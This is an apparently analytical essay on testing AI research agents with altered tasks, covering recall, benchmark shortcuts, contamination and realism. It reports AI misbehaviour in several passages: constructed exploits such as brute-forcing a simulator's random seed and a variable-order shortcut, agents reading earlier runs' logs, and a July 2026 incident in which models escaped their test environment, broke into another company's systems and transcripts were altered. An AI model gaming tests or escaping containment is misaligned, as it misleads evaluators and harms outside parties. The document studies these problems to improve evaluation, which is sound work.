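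The average pass rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the main set of 140 pairs, and by 26.0 and 16.5 points on two other sets. On the main set, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and Mistral-Large-3 from 64.5% to 23.6%. The agents were relying on general expectations about how computers behave, which are a kind of prior knowledge but not recall of an answer. Putting these scores into the opening calculation would give a recall share between 31% and 66%, even though the agents had no answers to recall.

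Singh and colleagues then told the agents exactly what had changed, without advising them what to do about it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The remaining loss shows that the altered tasks were harder even for an agent that knew about the change. The assumption of equal difficulty was therefore wrong here, although the designers had checked that every altered task was solvable.

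Telling the agents about the change helped even in some cases where they would have noticed it themselves. A judge model that read the logs found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated the method that had just failed, as the agent in the gene network did when it went back to G008.

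### Controls that separate the explanations

Anonymised pairs can supply the numbers missing from the opening calculation. The designer runs both the original and the variant a second time with the revealing names hidden. If hiding the names removes the memory and nothing else, the new scores show how often the agent succeeds by derivation alone. Call them $h_o$ for the originals and $h_v$ for the variants. With $O$ and $V$ as the scores under the real names, the recall share $r$ and the share $s$ of remembered cases in which the agent clings are

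$$r = \frac{O - h_o}{1 - h_o}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{r}\left(1 - \frac{V}{h_v}\right).$$

In the opening example, $O$ is 0.8 and $V$ is 0.5. If both hidden-name scores were 0.6, the agent would have recalled half of the original answers and repeated a third of those when the setting changed. If the hidden-name score were still 0.6 on the originals but only 0.5 on the variants, the agent would still have recalled half of the original answers, but it would have repeated none of them on the variants, which would just be harder than the originals.

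The estimate of $r$ becomes unreliable when agents can derive nearly every answer, as they could on Zhang and Li's gene questions, because recall then adds almost nothing to the score. Hiding names may also prevent agents from using helpful general knowledge as well as the remembered answer. Hiding them isn't always possible, either. A tester can replace the names of two training methods in a results table, but an agent that reads a network's code will recognise layer normalisation whatever the variable is called.

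Names don't matter in every task. Gogleva and colleagues report that an earlier test of their simulator compared invented gene names with real human ones in 320 sessions and found no effect. This makes sense because knowing about the real genes would not help an agent find a fault in simulated networks that have nothing to do with them. A test like this is useful for checking that anonymisation doesn't make a task harder for some unrelated reason.

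Designers can also match difficulty when they choose the tasks. Singh and colleagues ran a weak model on both versions of each task and used its pass rates to make sure their test sets covered a range of difficulties and drops in performance. This shows how difficulty is distributed but doesn't make the two versions equally hard. To get equally hard pairs, a designer could keep only those on which a model scores about the same with the names hidden. Matching on ordinary scores would wrongly discard the pairs on which memory made a difference.

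To find out whether an agent chose poor experiments or failed to use its evidence, a tester can give it a record that already contains the decisive result. An agent that succeeds with this record but fails when it chooses its own experiments probably chose them badly. If it still fails with the record, the tester can add what each candidate answer predicts, as Gogleva and colleagues did. In the warm-up example, the tester would give the agent the translation scores from all 60 training runs and then, if necessary, tell it that the original finding predicts a gap of about 26 points.

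Telling the agent about the change, as Singh and colleagues did, tests whether the agent struggles to discover the new condition or to work under it. The tester should also check that the agent understands what it has been told, as Wu and colleagues did for base-9 arithmetic. For the warm-up variant, the tester might ask the agent to write out the order of operations in one block of the network. But telling the agent that "normalisation now comes first" could remind it of the published exception, and it might then recall the new answer.

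All these comparisons still need null edits as a baseline. Akke and colleagues' results suggest that agents may change their answers too readily after a few noisy results, so a changed answer alone isn't a sign of good reasoning. The agents in Zhang and Li's single-cell tests passed the null-edit check, but a tester can't assume other agents would.

Human baselines would help most in judging when an agent's doubt about altered data is reasonable. Nobody seems to have given researchers the original and altered versions of the same tasks under the same conditions as the agents. Such a study would need one group that doesn't know the published finding, to test whether the altered version is harder to derive, and another that does, to measure how often well-informed scientists reject the altered data. If most experts also refused to believe that the eye's cone cells use a gene known from its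 rod cells, it would be hard to count an agent's refusal as a failure.

### Shortcuts left by the data generator

A pass can be misleading too. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 agent runs from 15 benchmarks for ways of scoring well without the skill under test. Before judging a score inflated, they normally require evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents has not inflated its score.

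One task in MLS-Bench, the machine learning benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, allows a shortcut. The agent has to write a method that works out, from data alone, which variables cause which. The direction is the hard part, because if two variables rise and fall together, the data may fit either one as the cause. But the program that generated the data listed every cause before its effects, so a method can get the directions right by letting only earlier variables cause later ones. This shortcut raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

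The auditors built this exploit themselves to test whether it would work. They found no misleading shortcuts in 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of MLS-Bench. The example therefore shows a weakness in the task, but not that agents take advantage of it. If they did, it would be hard to spot, because the code reads no hidden files and looks like a normal causal method.

A flip that reverses some of the causal links wouldn't expose a method that infers causal direction from the order of the variables. If the same program generated the new data, causes would again come before their effects, so the method would get every reversed link right without learning anything about direction from the data. Shuffling the variables would expose the shortcut. This null edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, but a method that depends on the order will fail.

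Simulators can also reveal answers through their random numbers. In another of the auditors' constructed examples, the agent had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The simulator's random seed, which determines everything it generates, was a visible setting. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first observation exactly, and then picked the best option every round. An agent studying an invented law could avoid experiments in the same way if it could run the simulator's code. Shao and colleagues recommend hiding or varying such settings.

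Sometimes a test's success criterion allows a shortcut. In the simulated gene networks, Opus 4.6 restored normal traits in all 20 networks of medium difficulty but scored only 55% on naming the faults. It could often compensate for a fault by changing a different gene further along the chain. If the test had checked only the traits, Opus 4.6 would have received full marks. Gogleva and colleagues avoided this by making the agent commit to a diagnosis before it could try any repair.

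### Old logs and answers on the web

An agent may also succeed by finding the answer in its workspace. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes two tests from ARIA, a British research funding agency. One puts an agent in five simulated worlds, from chemistry to ecology, each with about five invented rules. The other is an alloy task in which the agent mixes 40 compounds to get the best material and pays for each experiment. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders tried to read earlier attempts instead of working out the answer from new experiments.

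Leaked logs from earlier runs on the same variant contain the new answer, so an agent could pass every flip by reading them. If the logs come from the original task, an agent that copied the original answer from them would fail, and the failure would look like recall from training. Leaked logs also make repeated runs less informative. ARIA runs the alloy task 50 times for each version of its agent, but if later runs copied a lucky early one, the 50 scores would be weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

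ARIA now isolates each run and restricts what the agent can remember. In some versions of the alloy task, an agent may pass general strategy advice to later runs, but the software blocks specific settings and answers. Rowstron and Chadha consider the behaviour a fault in the set-up rather than cheating, since old logs are useful evidence to anyone trying to solve a problem. They also acknowledge that their scoring of the invented worlds counts the rules an agent finds but subtracts nothing for false ones, so an agent could gain by listing many guesses. They plan to add a penalty for false rules.

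An agent with web access can find answers in many more places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, their main agent retrieved the answer from the web for nearly a quarter of the questions and then almost always answered correctly. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The highest estimate comes from a set of only 149 biology and chemistry questions, where it would amount to about six answers.

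The effect can be larger when a question is based on a single paper. In Shao and colleagues' audit, the worst affected benchmark was Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI. Of 494 passing runs, 67% had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In a smaller, hand-labelled set, runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The auditors describe the difference of 0.447 as the effect of removing access to the answer, but some of it may reflect other differences between the two groups of runs.

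If an agent finds the original paper through web search and trusts its answer, it will fail the altered task, because the published answer is wrong there. Without a search log, the tester may blame the model's training. Search helps an agent pass only if someone has put the variant's own answer online. Testers therefore need to keep the search logs whether the agent passes or fails. Wang and colleagues also recommend isolated test environments, and questions that are private or freshly generated. Isolation would keep an agent from reading the literature, which is part of a research task, but a designer could supply a fixed library of papers that leaves out the original study and anything that gives away the new answer.

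Isolation can also fail. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) discuss a July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, but the independent investigation found that some of the transcripts had been altered. A tester who suspects a breach therefore can't rely on the agent's log alone and needs to monitor the environment's boundary separately. Angulo and colleagues argue that testers must record the model's access with each score, because it can differ between runs and a benchmark's designers can't guarantee it in advance.

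### How variants age

An altered task can detect recall only while its answer is unfamiliar to the model. Once the designers publish the task and its answer, later models may train on them, and an agent can pass by remembering the answer. Comparing the publication date with a model's knowledge cutoff gives some warning of this, though such dates are uncertain.

Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test set blocks only one route of contamination, so keeping an altered variant private is only a partial remedy. They classify contamination by the remedy that fails against it, and each of their categories has a counterpart among altered variants.

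| What the model learned in training | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The variant itself | The altered warm-up task and its answer key | Keep the variant private |
| Material that the variant was built from | A survey stating that warm-up is unnecessary when normalisation comes first | Search the literature before using the variant |
| A result published after the designers wrote the variant | A new paper that runs the same altered experiment | Use only models with earlier cutoffs, or replace the variant |
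| The general pattern of alterations | Many physics tasks in which only an exponent changes | Use new kinds of alteration |

The scheme's fifth category covers answers that an agent finds during the run, such as in old logs or on the web. Controls on training data cannot prevent this. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders applied the scheme to published evaluations, their agreement was low (a median of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly about when a category applied at all.

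The last row of the table matters even if every variant stays secret. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 terminal tasks. When half of those tasks were altered, the trained model passed 27.6% of new altered tasks, compared with 11.1% when none were. Its score on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The model had seen none of the test tasks, so the improvement must come from something more general than recalling them. It may have become better at adapting, which is what the researchers wanted, or it may have learned which kinds of change to expect. On another collection of tasks, its pass rate rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%, which suggests that some of what it learned was specific to the first collection.

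Agents trained this way could also start to suspect an alteration in every familiar task. They would then do well on variants by rejecting the original answer, even without good evidence against it. Designers can detect this by including unaltered originals, as Yang and colleagues did with their ordinary simulated room, and counting how often the agent reports a change that isn't there.

ARIA keeps the rules of its five worlds secret so that they don't enter training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are sensible or the scoring is fair. Designers of simulated laws can instead publish how the test works and generate a new law for each round. Variants built from real training runs cost far more to replace, so designers are more likely to keep using an old one after models have learned it.

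## Whether altered tasks are realistic research problems

A new variant with a carefully checked answer can still be a poor model of research. Researchers use published findings to decide which experiments are worth running and to recognise results that are probably caused by bugs. If agents fail a test because they know the literature, the test may be measuring something other than research ability. A designer who picks a change only because it makes the published answer wrong may also produce a question that no researcher would ask.

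Trusting a known result without checking it is often the right decision. Suppose a standard finding fails in a share $p$ of new settings, checking it costs $c$, and wrongly relying on it costs $L$. On average, a check is worthwhile only if

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose the finding fails in one setting in 20 and a check costs 600 dollars of computing. A researcher should then skip the check unless a mistake would cost more than 12,000 dollars. In a test of only altered variants, however, the probability of failure $p$ is 1. An agent with sensible habits for real research would be wrong every time it skipped a check, and an agent that always checked would look like the better scientist.

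### When a standard finding really fails

Standard findings sometimes fail in real research, and researchers need to notice when this happens. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case. Earlier researchers had found that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. An agent working on a related question trained models on only the style of such answers, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

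The expert who reviewed the agent's work thought this result was significant because it was unexpected. But the expert also suspected that the agent's small, home-made training sets largely caused it, since emergent misalignment is already hard to produce. The agent may have found a real exception or run too weak an experiment. To tell which, a researcher has to know the standard finding well and be willing to abandon it.

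Supporters of altered tasks argue that the tasks test only this last part. The score that Zhang and Li use carries no penalty for prior knowledge, and Wiemann and colleagues include "sometimes giving up preconceived notions entirely" among the skills that discovery requires. The argument is good when the agent already has decisive data, because the tester has already done the check. It is weaker when textbook knowledge reasonably outweighs a single file, as in the eye-cell example, and it doesn't justify posing a question that nobody would ask.

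Agents can also give up a belief too easily. In another run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to design a detector that warns when a certain kind of model is becoming less accurate on new data. It rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments on artificially changed data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". An agent like this might do well on altered tasks because it would drop the familiar answer at the first contrary result.

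Designers could guard against this by mixing variants with unaltered tasks whose first few results happen to point the wrong way. On those unaltered tasks, the agent should collect more data and keep the standard finding. The mixture would also bring $p$ closer to its value in practice.

### Five parts of realism

A task can be realistic in some respects and not others, so the table separates five aspects of realism. It covers one example of each main kind of alteration: moving the normalisation in the warm-up task, swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in the tendon data, and changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 1.5.

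| | Warm-up with normalisation first | Two genes swapped | Gravity with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the setting exist? | Yes | Only as an error in the file | No |
| Does the answer matter? | Yes, to anyone training such a network | No | No |
| Does prior knowledge help? | Yes, including the theory behind the finding | With the analysis, but the gene names mislead | With choosing experiments, but the known law misleads |
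| Is the evidence as noisy and costly as in practice? | Mostly, at small scale | As noisy, but the agent can't collect more | Usually not |
| Is the question as open? | Partly | No, there are four options | Partly |

The altered law of gravity conflicts with much more than one textbook formula. If the force on a planet in a circular orbit falls as $1/r^n$, the length $T$ of its year follows

$$T^2 \propto r^{\,n+1}.$$

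Real findings are connected to many others, and designers usually cut those connections when they alter a finding. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, Jupiter's year should last $5.2^{1.5}$ or about 11.9 Earth years, which is correct. With an exponent of 1.5, it would last only 7.9. A physicist could therefore reject the altered law by looking up the length of Jupiter's year, without running a new experiment. An agent in a simulated world has no such facts to check.

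Some edits make the evidence contradict itself. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) reversed five well-known ecological relationships in a collection of wildlife observations by changing dates, locations and facts about species. It did not change the photographs, which still showed each species in its usual habitat. The system's confirmed discoveries matched the altered tables. But the system checked every hypothesis against held-out records before accepting it, and that check would reject a remembered relationship even if the language model kept proposing it. The result is therefore encouraging about the system as a whole but less informative about the language model. It also leaves open what a careful ecologist should conclude when the photographs and tables disagree.

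Whether a task's answer matters is separate from whether its setting could exist. Nobody needs to know how strongly two masses attract each other in a universe that isn't ours, though a physicist would use the same experiments to study an unknown force. The swapped-genes task may not resemble real research even in its methods, because a biologist who found such a file would want to know how the error got there. The answer to the warm-up variant matters more, because people who train networks have to choose a warm-up length and would change their settings if the answer changed.

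Prior knowledge helps with all three examples, but in different ways. In the warm-up task, the theory that explains the original finding also predicts that moving the normalisation should matter, so an agent that understands the theory has an advantage over one that has only memorised the result, as it should in research. No comparable theory would lead a biologist to expect the gene swap, or a physicist to expect an exponent of 1.5, so deeper knowledge of the subject doesn't help an agent predict those changes.

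Many invented laws also come with unusually clean evidence. Yu and colleagues ran NewtonBench without measurement noise, and Zhao and colleagues used simulators that return the same result every time. An agent then has no reason to repeat an experiment, and a single reading can rule out a law. Huang and colleagues used more realistic simulators, which draw noise from nearby points in the real data, so the noise can vary across the range as it does in reality. The gene swap keeps the scatter of the original cells, but the agent can't request another sample. In the warm-up task, the agent uses compute on real training runs that vary by chance, although a result from a small translation model might not hold for a large one.

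None of the three examples lets the agent choose its own question. The tendon task offers four answers. In the gravity task the agent has to find the formula, but it is given the relevant variables, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* notes about NewtonBench in general. Working out what to measure can be the hardest part of a real investigation. In the warm-up task the agent can design its own experiments, but it is told to study warm-up, which is a large hint that something interesting happens there.

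The warm-up variant is the most realistic of the three, and it is also the one whose answer is already in the literature. More realistic variants tend to have published answers, probably because somebody is likely to study a setting that exists and whose answer matters. The exponent of 1.5 has no literature because nobody needs that exponent.

Designers can still compromise by choosing changes that nobody has to believe are true but that experts could not rule out without testing. The documented faults in Wan and Zhu's simulated laboratories are one example. Huang and colleagues had several language-model agents propose changes to each published law, discarded proposals that broke known scientific constraints, and had a judge choose one for its simplicity, physical plausibility and consistency with the source. A seismologist might propose the extra term in their earthquake formula.

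### Extending a published paper

To avoid testing recall, testers can also use unaltered findings published after a model's training cutoff, or give agents real research problems whose solutions are not public.

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked coding agents to extend 12 published papers, mostly on language models. The agent gets the paper, its code and written instructions for a new experiment. One of the papers, *WinoDict*, tested whether a language model can learn an invented word from a definition. In the extension, the agent has to replace the invented words with ordinary English ones, so the model must ignore a meaning it already knows. Another extension repeats Wu and colleagues' tests of reasoning and reciting on a different model.

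For each task, an expert first wrote a working solution and stored it privately. The testers ran the agent's code and compared its numbers with the expert's. Where results varied by chance, they ran the expert's code five times and accepted any result within two standard deviations of the average. They found no case in which this rule passed a wrong solution or failed a correct one.

The best agent in the main tests, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Edwards and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 42%, or 62% with hints about where to find the relevant code and settings. Adding step-by-step guidance to the hints lowered this to 50%. Newer models have since replaced both, and no results for current ones seem to be available.

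Recalling a finding helps little here, because the agent's code has to produce the right numbers when somebody else runs it. Two of the 12 extensions test ideas from other published papers, so a model may recall roughly how those experiments turn out, but it still has to write the code. Agents did no better on papers with more citations, which they could presumably recall better, although 12 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect. They did worse when the solution needed more lines of new code.

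The same design leaves out much of research. Edwards and colleagues did not let their agents run Python, so the agents never saw the results of the experiments they had written and could not draw conclusions from them. The instructions were also much clearer than those a researcher normally gets. A supervisor might suggest an idea in one sentence and leave the student to work out what it means. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say that realistic tasks are inherently hard to mark automatically.

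### Withholding the method

*ResearchGym* takes five machine learning papers from 2025 and removes each paper's new method from the code, leaving the datasets, the earlier methods and the scoring scripts. The agent has more freedom here because it has to invent a method that beats the earlier ones. To check that the tasks were sound, the designers put each missing method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores.

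The selection started with 1,387 papers and ended with five, partly because each paper needed public code, modest hardware requirements and a result that a program could score. These requirements make the marking reliable but the tasks less typical of research as a whole.

An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and 10 dollars of model use per run. It beat the best earlier method in only one of 15 runs. The task in that run was to explain a model's predictions about data that change over time, and the agent also beat the withheld method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had twice the time and money and were similarly unreliable. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to how current agents perform.

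One experiment gives a rough idea of how much remembering the paper would have helped. The designers told the agent the main idea behind the missing method, without code or settings. On a task about extracting information from materials science papers, its score rose to 83% of the published method's, compared with 49% for the best of three runs without the hint. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the run with the hint did slightly worse than the best run without it. Both runs with the hint still fell short of the earlier methods that the agent had been given, so at least for GPT-5, knowing the idea was not enough to match even those methods.

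The agents also relied heavily on familiar techniques. In more than 20 runs on the forgetting task, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the network with a penalty for changing important weights, though the designers had not asked for this combination. As in DiscoGen, the task has no particular wrong answer that would show an agent was repeating what it remembered.

To keep the solutions hidden, the designers restricted web searches to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. Neither step affects what a model learned in training. GPT-5.5's training data run to December 2025, after all five papers appeared, so the original tasks may now be in current models' training data.

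### Working on unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Each paper's authors wrote out its central question for the agent without hinting at an approach. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned the accuracy detector described above.

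Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. It then submitted a paper, which one of the original authors reviewed as they would for the conference. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their opening ideas resembled the researchers' early attempts, but they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped them too soon, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a further run on the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex showed many of the same weaknesses, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

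This is the most realistic of the alternatives, but its results are the least certain. There was no answer key, and each grade came from one reviewer who had already answered the question in a different way and knew that an AI had written the paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some of the core team were publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement in AI before the study began. They published the reviews so that others could check them. The detailed criticisms make it hard to believe that a blind reviewer would have accepted either paper, but a closer case would be much harder to judge.

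| Test | Sample | Cost of one run | Certainty of the answer | How long it stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | 12 tasks, five runs each per agent | About 1 to 5 dollars of model use for the better agents, plus up to 12 hours to execute the code | High, from an expert's working solution | While the solutions stay private and nobody publishes the same extension |
| *ResearchGym* | Five tasks with 39 parts, three runs each for the main agent | 10 to 20 dollars of model use and 12 to 24 hours | High for the score, though many methods could succeed | Until a model trains on the papers |
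| Kirgis and colleagues | Two questions, five runs including pilots | Up to 3,000 dollars of model use over six days, plus graphics processors and expert reviewing | Lower, from one informed reviewer per paper | Until the authors publish, as one team already has |

The studies seem to differ on what limits agents. The hints in *ResearchGym* suggested that carrying out an idea was harder than finding one, whereas Kirgis and colleagues saw competent engineering and poor judgement. Newer models may have become better at engineering. The budgets also differed by a factor of 300, and a scoring script can't penalise a dull idea as a reviewer can.

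All three approaches limit how much memory can help, but none was designed to show what an agent does when its memory is wrong, which an altered variant tests directly. The two kinds of test could be combined if researchers who find that a well-known result fails in a new setting gave the question to a tester before publishing. The setting would be real, someone would already have thought it worth studying, and the researchers' data would supply the answer. The tester could then score the agent's conclusion instead of the quality of a whole paper. Such cases are probably rare, and each would stay secret only until publication.

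### Whether scores on altered tasks predict research performance

There seems to be no direct evidence that agents' results on altered variants predict their results on open-ended research, because no published study appears to have run the same set of agents on both and compared them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have each been run on the altered-law test of Huang and colleagues and on at least one of the unpublished questions, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

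The nearest evidence comes from the natural sciences. Huang and colleagues scored 14 models on how well their formulas fitted real scientific data and on how much of an altered law they recovered. Models that did well with altered laws also tended to do well with real data, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two average scores. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest model, barely changes this figure.

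The correlation between scores on altered tasks and research performance across 14 models is limited evidence that the tasks are realistic, because stronger models do better on most tests. Even a spelling test might correlate with research performance across the same models. To be useful, a score on altered tasks would have to improve predictions based on ordinary test scores, and Huang and colleagues did not examine whether it does. Fitting a formula to an existing dataset is also only a small part of research.

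The relationship almost disappears at the level of individual problems. GPT-6's scores on the real and altered versions of each problem had a correlation of only 0.06, so a good score on an altered law is almost no help in predicting how well the model will fit the real data for the same problem. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 also did not clearly carry over to real data. GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher on the altered laws but only 1.2 points higher on fitting real data, and the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

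Zhao and colleagues also compared models on real and altered laws from recent papers. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to choose its own experiments, its success rate fell from 20.8% to 6.9% on the real laws, and it also fell on the altered ones. Qwen3.7 Plus's rate fell from 13.9% to 6.9% on the real laws but stayed at 6.9% on the altered ones. A tester using only the altered laws would have found Terra's weakness but missed Qwen's, though each figure comes from only 72 runs.

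A proper study would give many agents altered machine learning tasks, ordinary benchmarks and unpublished research questions. Reviewers would judge the resulting papers without knowing which agent wrote each one. With only ten agents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. If each agent worked on ten questions with the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, model use alone could cost $300,000, and experts would have 100 papers to review.
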